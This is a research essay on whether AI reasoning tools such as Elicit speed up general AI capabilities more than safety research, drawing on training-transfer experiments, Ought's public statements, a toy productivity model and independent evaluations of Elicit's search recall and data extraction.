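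Some of this harm is superficial. Li and colleagues trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles with one prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. It scored 73.2% on a set of maths problems with that template and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one. The model could still do maths, so testing with the wrong template can make a specialised model look much more specialised than it is.

The order of training also matters. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further training on maths cut this to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Training on maths first and then science gave a science score of 40.8%. A model trained on maths, science and logic together scored 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, both higher than the scores from training on either subject alone.

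A dataset that improves one kind of reasoning but makes a model worse at everything else would do little to keep progress narrow, because a developer of general models can mix it with data on other subjects and keep the benefit without most of the damage.

### Training on open-ended tasks

In recent experiments, training on writing, advice and other tasks without a single right answer has had mixed effects on general ability.

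*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes training two models mainly on following instructions, writing and making decisions in given scenarios. One of them, a Qwen model that was already strong in maths, barely changed on general tests. Its science score fell from 62.8% to 62.1%, and its AIME score rose from 80.7% to 81.3%. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, gained 7.1 points in science and 2.6 on AIME. The Qwen result is close to the goal of differential capability development, but the GLM result shows that a builder can't count on achieving it with another model. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports results that fell between these two. After training on open-ended tasks, performance in maths, code editing and long-context reasoning was stable or slightly better.

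If training transfers between open-ended tasks, a builder might be able to improve several forms of reasoning support with one dataset. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training a model to follow instructions, with each answer graded against written criteria, raised its score on Chinese legal reasoning by 8.85 points. Scores rose by 10.7 points on advisory questions, but by only 3.2 on case analysis that depended on legal knowledge. Training on maths did not improve the starting model's score.

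Practice on one type of forecasting question also improves forecasting on others. The agents in *FutureWorld* (2026) trained on yes-or-no questions about real events and got better at forecasting in most subjects and in other question formats. Negotiation practice seems to help less broadly. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at haggling in one simulated marketplace raised a model's score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. But practice at job interviews, which had some of the broadest benefits, raised scores in the other settings by only 0.026 on average.

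The result that should worry builders most is that training a model on office work improved its software engineering. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-weight Qwen model on 363 long tasks, such as finding a company's software contracts and recommending which to renew. None involved software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

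Ritchie and colleagues argue that the model had learned to keep track of its goals and check its work. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its programming attempts, up from 37.5%, and its changes to the code became much shorter. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data, and they ran the experiment once on one model. Before reinforcement learning, the model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another AI, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may have come from copying that model's habits. Even so, a good literature review also takes planning, tracking evidence and checking, and a model that learned these habits from literature reviews might become a better programmer too.

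### How a prompt became a training method

A technique can apply far beyond the data its inventors used. In early 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solved more problems when the prompt included examples worked out in steps, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step" (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). Adding the sentence raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. It did little for common-sense questions or for small models.

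The model now wrote out intermediate results before answering and could use them in later steps, though its weights had not changed. Developers then began to train models to do this without being asked. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model was already learning from its own worked solutions in 2022. OpenAI and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to much longer reasoning, OpenAI with o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025. Huan and colleagues describe R1 as an extension of chain-of-thought prompting.

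The training set-up still uses the original idea. Li and colleagues reproduce the template for an early version of R1, which tells the model to think about its reasoning before it answers. Xie and colleagues used a similar prompt and penalised answers that skipped the reasoning. During training, their model's answers grew from about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,000, and it began to check its work, although the puzzles included no examples of how to do so.

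Reasoning models' practice of writing out their reasoning before answering therefore comes from step-by-step prompting, and it is an important part of how they work. But to build them, developers also needed capable pretrained models, large sets of problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning that worked at scale. If Kojima and colleagues had never published, Wei and colleagues' version of the technique would still have been available. The technique had a very large side effect on general capabilities, but publishing one paper about it probably made much less difference.

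Other developers can copy a training technique as quickly as they can copy a prompt. Xie and colleagues had applied R1's way of scoring answers to logic puzzles by February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek described it. They worked from the description alone, since DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training code or data.

### Learning from human feedback

Training AI with human feedback began partly as a safety technique. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips looked better. This let people teach goals that they could recognise but not easily define. The method trains a reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the system to earn higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022,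 people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It also helped turn language models into ChatGPT, released that year.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far its benefits spread. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the answers to maths problems, while a reward model scored replies to open-ended chat prompts without seeing any correct answers. A third copy trained on half of each. Scores are in per cent:

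| Training | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 |

Chat training improved maths and programming about as much as maths training did, which weakens the hope that a method for questions without checkable answers would help only with those questions. However, chat training would improve maths and programming much less for a developer who already trains on maths. Replacing half the maths prompts with chat prompts changed maths and programming scores by little more than a point, but raised the conversation score by 16.6 points. Human feedback would therefore help that developer much more with conversation than with maths or programming.

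Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning as well as pleasing style. Another AI model assigned their conversation scores, so part of the gain in those scores could reflect a style that AI judges rate highly. The scores don't show that the model became better at judging difficult arguments.

### What scaffolding adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) measures improvements made after pretraining by the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. The methods it covers are prompting, scaffolding, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and light further training. On the benchmarks they were designed for, most of the methods matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. The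 added training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from 2023 models and tasks that favoured the methods, so they can't be assumed to hold for current models or for a model's abilities as a whole.

More recent evidence comes from giving a model many attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the original Qwen model was right 15.7% of the time on AIME 2024 with a single attempt. With four attempts, it solved 32.3% of the problems at least once, close to the 33.5% that the maths-trained model achieved with one. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 90% at least once. A scaffold that perfectly picked out correct answers could therefore help this model as much as 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, but it would use more computing power per question.

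Tools that support reasoning usually have no perfect way to identify the correct answer. A model could write 1,024 analyses of a licensing law, but someone would still have to decide which was best. Scaffolds for this kind of work have to help in other ways, such as finding evidence or checking that no steps are skipped. This help can be substantial. Metaculus estimates that scaffolding puts forecasting bots about nine months ahead of plain models.

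Prompts can also carry methods from one subject to another. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes giving models worked examples from a different field. Only models above a certain level of ability reliably benefited. The examples helped mainly when they shared a structure with the new problem, and adding more did not consistently help. A library of good arguments might therefore become more useful as models improve, even if no model is trained on it.

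But developers can turn good scaffolding into training data. If a scaffold makes a model check every source, another model can learn careful checking from the successful runs. After Ritchie and colleagues trained their model on just 3,000 successful attempts, it tested its code more often with the same scaffold as before, so the habit was now in its weights.

### Choosing between a dataset, a method and a product

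Suppose a small organisation wants AI to give better policy advice. It could collect expert assessments of policy arguments, invent a better way to train models on such assessments, or build a tool that finds evidence and helps users compare options.

A dataset is the easiest kind of tool to test for spillover into other kinds of reasoning. The organisation can train a copy of a model on it, then test the copy on programming, maths and AI research tasks as well as policy advice. It should start with a model that has already had reasoning training, because a raw model improves at maths after almost any practice, which would make the dataset look riskier than it is. It should also use each model's normal template, check that the starting scores are believable, and test more than one model family, because transfer varies between families.

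The organisation can also decide how much reasoning to include in the training data. In Ren, Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing the long reasoning from maths solutions cut the improvement in programming from 17.6 points to 2.8. But the model also learned far less maths, with its improvement on AIME, a maths competition, falling from 51.3 points to 2.3. Similarly, training on expert verdicts with short explanations may improve other skills less than training on full records of how experts thought, but it may also be much less useful for the intended task. Facts about particular laws and institutions are safer to include, because they help with policy and do little for programming.

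A new training method is harder to contain, because others can apply it to any subject and its inventors can't test every use in advance. Developers of general models also want the methods most useful for policy advice, such as reliable ways to score an argument when the right answer isn't known. The case for working on a method is strongest if the organisation expects others to find it soon and can use the time before then to improve policy advice. Keeping the method private would limit its spread, but would also prevent others who build tools to support reasoning from using it.

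A product that follows a fixed procedure has the least direct effect on general models. It can improve advice by searching legislation, recording sources and laying out objections, without changing a model's weights. The organisation can keep the effect small by not selling its users' successful runs as training data or turning the procedure into a general-purpose planner. The fees it pays to a model company would still help fund general models.

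## How Elicit's effect on AI progress was judged

A research assistant can speed up AI even if its maker never trains a general model. AI developers may use it in their research or copy the methods behind it. Part of its revenue goes to the companies that supply its models, and its success may encourage more investment in AI. Others may reuse its infrastructure, such as the code or search engine. All of these apply to Elicit to some extent, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

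### How Elicit could speed up AI

Some AI developers use Elicit, including staff at OpenAI. Elicit's 2023 funding announcement gave the example of listing all the datasets researchers have used to study logical reasoning, which would be useful to them. Elicit did not say what OpenAI's staff used it for, and some of them work on safety. Elicit's recruitment page, *Shape the future of research*, lists computer science among the fields whose experts the company helps.

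Elicit can now do more of this research itself. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that he uploaded an old workshop paper from his machine learning PhD and had Elicit redo some of the computational experiments, which took about ten minutes. Redoing one old paper is weak evidence about current research, but running experiments is closer to building AI than finding papers is.

In its *AMA*, a question session held in August 2022, Ought said it hoped other developers would adopt its approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". It named researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and New York University who were interested in factored cognition. One was Jonathan Uesato, whose team at DeepMind published its comparison of process and outcome supervision later that year. But Ought probably doesn't deserve much credit or blame for the spread of these ideas. In its essay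 on supervising processes, Ought wrote that it had almost no new ideas and that any credit belonged mainly to Christiano and Uesato.

Elicit also pays for other companies' models, and Ought was one of the first customers to fine-tune GPT-3. These payments can't have mattered much early on, because even Elicit's entire $9 million of seed funding would have been a small sum for a leading AI developer. It is harder to tell whether Elicit's success drew new money into AI, because its investors might otherwise have backed another AI start-up.

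Ought publicly released Ergo, a forecasting library licensed for anyone to reuse, and ICE, a code library for combining calls to language models. One participant in the question session was considering merging Ergo with a similar project. Ought had much more ambitious plans for the software behind Elicit. It hoped that a user could one day describe a new task in a sentence, and the system would plan how to do it, criticise and improve the plan, and carry it out using models and contractors. Other developers could use such a system for almost anything, including collecting training data for general models, so Elicit's effect on AI progress depends partly on whether it keeps such software to itself.

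### Stuhlmüller's answer in 2022

In April 2022, a reader who was a fan of Elicit raised two worries in the comments under *Ought's theory of change*. The first was that Elicit might make companies, militaries and government institutions more competent without making them more careful or altruistic. The second was that it might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. The reader expected that Ought would have little control over its insights and that others could easily replicate a public product, so they asked whether Ought had considered putting less emphasis on commercial success and more on designing safe systems.

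Stuhlmüller replied that he wanted less careful people to use Elicit, because it would help them notice unintended consequences and act more in line with their values. "In a sense, we're all less careful actors right now," he wrote. He said Ought would favour more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and would monitor use to prevent misuse. As a nonprofit, Ought had no obligation to succeed commercially, but he thought the best outcome would be a widely adopted product that made it easier for everyone to think through the consequences of their actions.

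On AI progress, Stuhlmüller expected Elicit to reduce existential risk overall. He listed three effects:

- (a) Elicit would lead to more and better thinking about how to reduce existential risk.
- (b) It would shift machine learning towards systems that are easier to align.
- (c) It would make some contribution to machine learning capabilities.

He expected (a) and (b) to outweigh (c). He argued that anyone who worries that (c) is large must think Elicit is very useful. In that case, it should also be very useful in other fields, including AI safety, so a larger (c) would come with a larger (a) and (b).

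Ought also planned to shift the balance away from (c) by focusing on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual research, who try to work out how to align powerful AI mainly by thinking about it. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that Ought was "not doing this very well today". He thought it would be surprising if Elicit, with that focus, advanced capabilities much compared with tools and organisations built to do so.

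The reader was still a little uneasy about helping everyone plan better, because important decision-makers rarely seem to care enough about the worst risks, even when people can predict and plan for them reasonably well, as with pandemics. Stuhlmüller answered that he was only giving his current guess, and that Ought would study Elicit's effects and the likely effects of new features, and change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

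### Why equal gains are not enough

A tool good enough to help AI developers a lot would plausibly also help safety researchers. But this doesn't show that the tool does more good than harm, because the benefit can grow along with the harm and still be too small to outweigh it.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 30,000 people work on AI capabilities and 300 on safety. Building very powerful AI takes 300,000 years of one person's work, and learning to make it safe takes 3,600. Without a research assistant, very powerful AI arrives after 10 years, when safety researchers have done only 3,000 of the 3,600 years of work needed. The table shows what happens if an assistant makes each group more productive.

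| Assistant | Gain for capabilities | Gain for safety | Powerful AI arrives after | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10.0 years | 3,000 |
| Equally useful to both | 10% | 10% | 9.1 years | 3,000 |
| More useful for safety | 5.3% | 25% | 9.5 years | 3,563 |
| More useful for capabilities | 10% | 2% | 9.1 years | 2,782 |

If safety and capabilities researchers both become 10% more productive, there is still one unit of safety work for every 100 units of capabilities work. Safety researchers work faster but have less time, so they are just as far behind when powerful AI arrives. It also arrives about 11 months sooner, which leaves less time for things the assistant can't speed up, such as passing laws or research that has to happen in sequence. A more useful assistant would cut that time further without improving the ratio of safety to capabilities work.

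Stuhlmüller's argument therefore also requires Elicit to increase safety research by a larger percentage than capabilities research. This could be true if reading time limits safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. In the table's third row, safety researchers spend 40% of their time reading and comparing arguments, while capabilities researchers spend 10%. The assistant halves that time for both. This frees 20% of a safety researcher's week, which raises their output by 25%, and 5% of a capabilities researcher's week, which raises theirs by 5.3%. Capabilities researchers also need computing power for experiments, which faster reading doesn't provide.

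Ought tried to make this premise true by planning to focus on safety research. In the example, the plan nearly closes the gap, but powerful AI still arrives six months sooner.

Stuhlmüller's other benefit, (b), could also change the result, because AI systems that are easier to align need less safety work. Reducing that work from 3,600 years to 3,000 would be enough to make AI safe in time, even if the assistant helped both groups equally. However, this benefit doesn't automatically grow as Elicit gets more useful. Customers may like Elicit mainly because the language model behind it is good, and competitors can copy its features without supervising each step. If developers do adopt step supervision because it gives better results, as it did in the mathematics experiments, general capabilities will improve too.

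Elicit's effect on capabilities needs to be compared with its effect on safety, not just with the effect of organisations that deliberately work on capabilities. Elicit surely contributes much less to capabilities than a leading AI lab does. But by Stuhlmüller's own reasoning, if Elicit isn't useful enough to help capabilities much, it may not help safety much either.

### What Ought knew about its users

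In 2022, there was only weak evidence that Elicit suited safety research better than general machine learning research. The user who told Ought that Elicit was better for general machine learning had mostly stopped trying it for alignment after a few searches turned up nothing, apparently because Elicit did not cover forums such as LessWrong.

This was one person's experience, but it fits how Elicit worked. At the time, Elicit was best at questions about how one thing affects another, such as a drug's effect on a disease, and it took its papers from an academic database. Conceptual safety research has few such studies to search. Ought planned to add think tank publications and users' own notes, and to handle questions such as "What are the best arguments for and against this claim?" These changes would have made Elicit much more useful to conceptual researchers. In August 2022, Ought said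 it was still working on adding sources beyond the academic database.

Ought also had some evidence that its users included people who cared about AI risk. At least 8% of its about 1,500 monthly users, or at least 120 people, were explicitly connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or with the rationality community, which is interested in better reasoning. Many people in both groups worry about AI. Ought based the figure on where users worked or how they had heard about Elicit.

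Many of these people probably did not work on AI safety. For example, Ought was learning from researchers at GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which study charities and wellbeing. But researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies AI policy, had cited Elicit in three publications. Users outside these communities could also have done some work useful for safety.

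The share of users in each field can be misleading, however, because the safety field was so small. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) estimated the size of most of the groups they covered, and their figures add up to roughly 240 people. They estimated that OpenAI had about 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers.

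If a tenth of 250 safety researchers and a hundredth of 50,000 machine learning researchers used Elicit, it would have 20 machine learning users for every safety user. But if each user saved the same amount of time, the percentage gain would be ten times larger for safety. Elicit could therefore have been differential even if safety researchers were a small share of its users. To find out, Ought would have needed to know what fraction of each field used Elicit and how much it helped them.

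Elicit's total effect on AI progress in 2022 was probably small. By August, Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users, who said it saved them one or two hours a week. If 500 of them worked on machine learning and each saved an hour and a half, they would have saved 750 hours a week, about the work of 19 full-time people. That would be a gain of less than 0.04% for a field of 50,000 people. The estimate relies on users' own reports of the time they saved and leaves out any effect from copied methods or new investment.

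The issue came up again in the August question session, when Yonatan Cale asked whether he was right that Ought did not believe it was advancing capabilities relevant to AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). Ought corrected his reading of its safety argument but did not say whether it was advancing those capabilities.

Later, Lorenzo Buonanno asked what Ought thought about speeding up technology in general, and whether it expected Elicit to speed up AGI research meaningfully. Neither the session page, as of August 2026, nor Stuhlmüller's comment history shows an answer. Stuhlmüller had addressed a similar question four months earlier, so the missing answer is not evidence of bad faith. But his earlier answer left open whether Elicit would help safety research by a larger percentage than capabilities research, which Buonanno would have needed to know.

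### What outsiders thought

Some AI safety researchers had supported the idea of building tools like Elicit before this exchange. In an earlier comment, Stuhlmüller quoted Ajeya Cotra's argument that people should realise models' full potential to help with hard-to-measure work at every stage of AI progress, so that they enter each new stage with the best possible assistants for forecasting, policy advice and research. Beth Barnes had recommended supporting companies like Ought that built products to help people understand the world. In these passages, neither researcher estimated how much such tools would speed up AI.

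Larsen and Lifland published a more detailed assessment in August 2022, in which Lifland, who had worked at Ought, wrote the opinion on Ought. Like Stuhlmüller, he separated helping researchers reason about AI risk from promoting process-based systems. He was fairly optimistic about the first, but thought Ought was advertising Elicit "too broadly" to researchers in general, because he did not know whether speeding up all of science was good or bad. He preferred a version focused on alignment and perhaps other research about the long-term future. He had heard that Ought might be working on one.

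Lifland was much less hopeful about promoting process-based systems. He thought three things would all have to happen for this to prevent a catastrophe, and gave a rough probability for each, assuming that the previous ones had happened:

- Process-based systems can compete with end-to-end training for AGI: 10%.
- They are also much better aligned while being just as capable: 3%.
- Ought builds AGI or strongly influences the organisation that does: 1%.

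Multiplying these gives 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Lifland thought the work still had value, but he didn't find it one of the most promising approaches. Under one proposal for valuing reductions in existential risk, and assuming a 50% risk from AI, such a chance would be worth between $17 million and $167 million.

Lifland gave these numbers off the cuff, and the last two seem low. Process-based systems could be useful without being the deciding factor between catastrophe and safety, and ideas can reach a leading lab through many people. Still, leading developers have relied heavily on outcome-based training since then, which supports Lifland's doubts about the first step. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that "all the models are outcome trained", and said companies, including his own, were trying to patch the resulting problems one level up. If Lifland was even roughly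 right, (b) is too unlikely to add much to Stuhlmüller's argument, which then depends almost entirely on (a).

Larsen, who wrote most of the survey, did not give a separate opinion on Ought. But he ended by saying that he was usually not excited about work that improves capabilities "even if it does more to help safety", which would count against Ought if Elicit sped up AI noticeably. He expected the safety field to keep growing exponentially until AGI, so that most safety work would happen near the end of that period.

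If the AI safety field doubles in size every two years, it does about 30% of a decade's work in the last year. If AGI arrives a year early, the field loses its most productive year. An assistant that helps safety researchers somewhat more than capabilities researchers may not make up for that. Larsen said his view could change if alignment needed a lot of thinking that a larger team couldn't do faster.

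Larsen's main complaints about capabilities concerned other organisations. He wished Anthropic would publish less, and thought the main effect of OpenAI's work was to advance capabilities. Neither he nor Lifland made a similar complaint about Ought, apart from Lifland's doubts about speeding up science. They may have thought that a lab of ten people using other companies' models was too small to matter much. That was a reasonable view in 2022, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a larger Elicit with more capable agents.

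### What Elicit has said as a company

Part of Stuhlmüller's 2022 answer stopped applying in September 2023, when Elicit became a company with investors who expected a return. A year earlier, Ought had said in the question session that balancing research with users' needs would probably be harder as a for-profit. Ought's board still thought the change was the best way to pursue its mission, because Elicit could raise money and grow.

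In a mission statement that October, Elicit said it expected AI to reach human-like reasoning, at superhuman quality and quantity, within 2 to 20 years. It thought it would be easier to train AI to produce answers that look good than answers that are well reasoned, and it wanted to direct machine thinking towards true beliefs and good decisions. A post on AI safety nine days later described two contributions Elicit hoped to make: better reasoning about important decisions, and a working example of process supervision that would influence other companies, including those that build general models. These match Stuhlmüller's (a) and (b), but the post does not discuss (c).

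The first contribution had also become broader. In 2022, Stuhlmüller planned to shift the balance toward safety by supporting safety researchers in particular. The plan in the 2023 post covers technical alignment research, but also AI policy, international coordination and helping people behave more wisely in general. Wider use could reduce many risks caused by people, but makes it harder to argue that Elicit helps safety work more than other work.

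In 2024, Elicit argued for what it called alignment windfalls, cases where safer AI also brings companies immediate value. These windfalls are a good reason to expect companies to adopt safer methods without regulation. But they make the problem with (c) worse, because methods that make AI more valuable also attract investment in AI.

Stuhlmüller came closer to a test of differential progress in Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), where he wanted people's understanding to grow faster than their power to act. He thought there might be only 6 to 12 months between human-level AI and superintelligence, so people needed good reasoning tools before then. He also invited the audience to question whether such tools would appear anyway as AI improved. If they would, building them early would make less difference.

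Some of the tools he described would need abilities that are useful far beyond decision support. One was a system like AlphaGo for scenario planning, which would search an enormous tree of possible events and responses and plan for them better than any person could. Such a system could also plan a research programme for building more capable AI.

*What's going on in AI?*, an excerpt from Elicit's April 2026 investor update, gives the clearest standard for judging the company's effect. It puts the median forecast for AI matching human researchers in AI development at around 2030. In its account, society can either slow AI down and use the time to prepare, or keep the pace and use early AI systems to prepare faster. According to the update, the more AI helps with planning and coordination "relative to how much it increases risk", the closer the second option comes to slowing down. This standard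 compares AI's help with its added risk, which Stuhlmüller's 2022 argument did not do, but the update does not estimate either effect for Elicit.

The update also explains how Elicit now tries to help with questions whose answers are hard to check. It turns them into tasks that a model can check more easily, for instance by splitting them up, tracing claims to their sources and looking for inconsistencies. Developers of general models would want to copy a general method for doing this, but they are likely to look for one themselves, so Elicit's work might lead them to have one only slightly sooner.

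Elicit has concentrated on health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. The work is valuable, combines scientific, economic and regulatory evidence, and produces answers that are hard to check. But Elicit acknowledges that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of powerful AI. It also says a significant part of the work is persuasion, since drug companies have to convince authorities that their products are worthwhile. Ought had hoped that the use of AI for good reasoning would advance faster than its use for purposes such as persuasion. Elicit suggests that helping regulators as well could raise the standard of argument on both sides.

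This focus probably reduces Elicit's direct effect on AI capabilities, because a better estimate of a drug's value does little to help someone train a language model or make AI safer. Elicit plans to use the money and experience from this work to expand into policy and government sooner than it would in more normal times. It also wants a presence at leading AI companies, where better reasoning could help staff decide whether a model is safe to release, or how to train a more capable one.

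## What research assistants have been shown to do, and for whom

Independent researchers have tested how well Elicit finds relevant studies for a systematic review and extracts details from them. A reviewer who has only half the studies, or the wrong numbers from them, is less likely to reach a sound conclusion. Still, doing both tasks well wouldn't prove that Elicit improves anyone's judgement.

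### Finding the studies

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, took four recent health reviews, two of them Golder's own, and put their questions to Elicit. In February and March 2025, they used the mode that Elicit offers for systematic reviews. It picked the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had edited to match the original review. They measured recall, the share of all eligible studies that a search finds:

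| Review | Eligible studies | Elicit | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 35.6% | 91.1% |
| Average | | 39.5% | 94.5% |

Elicit fell far short of the 90% that Lau and Golder give as the minimum for a systematic review. It did best on the fertility review, perhaps because drug trials have clearer criteria than public health programmes.

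This comparison slightly overstates how well the conventional searches performed, because the total includes only eligible studies that the original reviewers or Elicit found. A study that both missed doesn't lower the result for either. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, including four fertility trials that were not in MEDLINE or Embase, two large medical databases.

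Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It left 91 of them out of its top 500 and rejected the other 34 during screening. Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that Elicit used, contained 76 of the 91, so the main problem was the ranking. Even perfect screening of the 500 would have raised average recall only to about 56%.

Elicit's visible steps helped Lau and Golder find some of its mistakes. A spreadsheet of the criteria each paper met showed that Elicit had accepted nine papers published before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. It had also scored two copies of one paper differently, accepting one and rejecting the other. Ought had hoped that showing each step would let people catch errors like these. But Lau and Golder found the selection of the top 500 papers, the step that lost the most studies, much less transparent than an ordinary database search.

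On average, 41.8% of the papers Elicit accepted were eligible, compared with 7.55% of those that the conventional searches returned. This comparison overstates Elicit's advantage, because its papers had already been screened and the conventional results had not. Before screening, known eligible studies made up only about 6% of Elicit's 500 papers, so its search was no more precise than the conventional ones. Elicit saved the first round of screening but wrongly rejected some studies.

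Lau and Golder also describe an earlier test by Bernard and colleagues, who searched Elicit in April 2023 and found 3 of the 17 studies in an existing review, or 17.6%. Calculated the same way, Lau and Golder's four results were 25.0%, 24.0%, 66.7% and 29.3%. Elicit may have improved in the two years between the tests, but the topics differed, and in a set of 17 studies, finding one more or one fewer changes the result by about six percentage points.

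Elicit has changed since then. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* describes using it in July 2026, when it ranked 5,000 papers for a single question. A list ten times as long could recover many of the studies that Elicit used to leave out, so 39.5% is probably a poor guide to its recall now, but it can't recover studies that the screening wrongly rejects. The researchers used Elicit for a quick overview and planned conventional searches to extend it.

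General-purpose models had similar trouble. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of attempts to automate medical guidelines, found that language models could write search queries but could not yet run a search or screen papers reliably enough for systematic reviews.

### Extracting the details

Elicit does better once it has the right papers. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared it with ChatGPT on 30 papers from three finished reviews. In July 2024, each tool extracted the study's design, the participants' characteristics and the data on the review's main outcome. Two people had already extracted the same details independently, which gave the researchers 90 reference answers. They counted an answer as correct if it left out no more than one data point:

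| Detail | Elicit | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' characteristics | 100% | 90% |
| Study design | 100% | 97% |
| Main outcome | 77% | 80% |
| All three | 92% | 89% |

Elicit and ChatGPT differed by 3.3 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval −5.2 to 11.9), so the test can't show which tool was better. Both did worst on the main outcome, which matters most for a review's conclusion. Elicit gave four answers containing made-up or wrongly labelled data, and ChatGPT gave three.

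The two tools rarely made the same mistake. At least one was wrong on 20 of the 90 details, but both were wrong on only four, and they made an identical error on one. Comparing their answers would therefore have revealed a disagreement on 19 of those 20 details. Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest letting AI replace the second person who extracts data, who would instead resolve disagreements between the AI and the first person.

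*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) also found that Elicit had trouble with results. It compared Elicit's answers on seven details of 20 randomised trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written and checked. Elicit gave at least as much correct information as the reviewers in 50% of cases, left out something important in 45.7%, and gave different or wrong information in 4.3%. It gave more detail than the reviewers on study design in all 20 trials, but less on the effects of the treatment in 19 of them.

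A research assistant also has to recognise when a paper doesn't contain the answer. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* describes a test with 11 questions about each of 33 papers. Human reviewers found relevant information for 74% of the 363 question-paper pairs. Elicit answered all but one of the 363, so it almost never missed information, but in 27% of cases it gave an answer that the reviewers thought the paper didn't contain. GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, did this in 15% of cases but missed information in 21%.

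The researchers summarised these results with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Elicit agreed with the reviewers about whether information was present in roughly 73% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4 Turbo. A tool that always gave an answer would have agreed in 74%. Elicit's kappa was slightly below zero, so whether it answered was no guide to whether the paper contained the information. GPT-4 Turbo's kappa was hardly any better, at below 0.10.

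### Competition from general models

If a general chatbot extracts data as well as Elicit, Elicit's developers haven't advanced that ability beyond what general models can already do. Another evaluation, *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, found that the same model agreed with human reviewers 92.4% of the time and made errors in 5.2% of the data. Elicit's main advantage in Helms Andersen and colleagues' test was convenience. They could upload all the papers at once and apply each prompt to every paper, whereas with ChatGPT they had to start a new chat and enter three prompts for each paper.

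Elicit's convenience is worth paying for, and it comes from scaffolding and the interface, which do little to improve general models. Elicit is therefore an example of what Forethought calls differential application development, which is less ambitious than Ought's original aim of improving machine learning itself.

These tests used models from 2024. The research agents that general AI companies now sell are closer rivals to Elicit, because they search for papers and read them without a person uploading each one. In Stuhlmüller's informal test, such agents did not analyse every one of about 100 papers, so Elicit may still be better at applying the same procedure to every document. A fair comparison would be to give Elicit and the agents the four questions Lau and Golder used and count the eligible studies each missed.

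### Faster work and better conclusions

Lau and Golder cite Elicit's claim that it shortens a review by up to 80%, saving 16 hours, but they did not measure time themselves. Those two figures suggest a task that takes about 20 hours. Helms Andersen and colleagues put the average systematic review at 67 weeks from start to finish, so Elicit's claim probably concerns a much smaller piece of work.

Even a reliable measurement of time saved would not show whether people reach better conclusions. Suppose 20 trials of equal size have tested a treatment, and an assistant finds only eight. If those eight are a random selection, their average result will probably be about right but less certain. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, will be √(20/8), or about 1.6, times as large. A reviewer in a hurry might reasonably accept that. But if the assistant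 tends to find trials whose abstracts report a clear benefit, the treatment will look better than it is, and the reviewer will have no sign of the bias.

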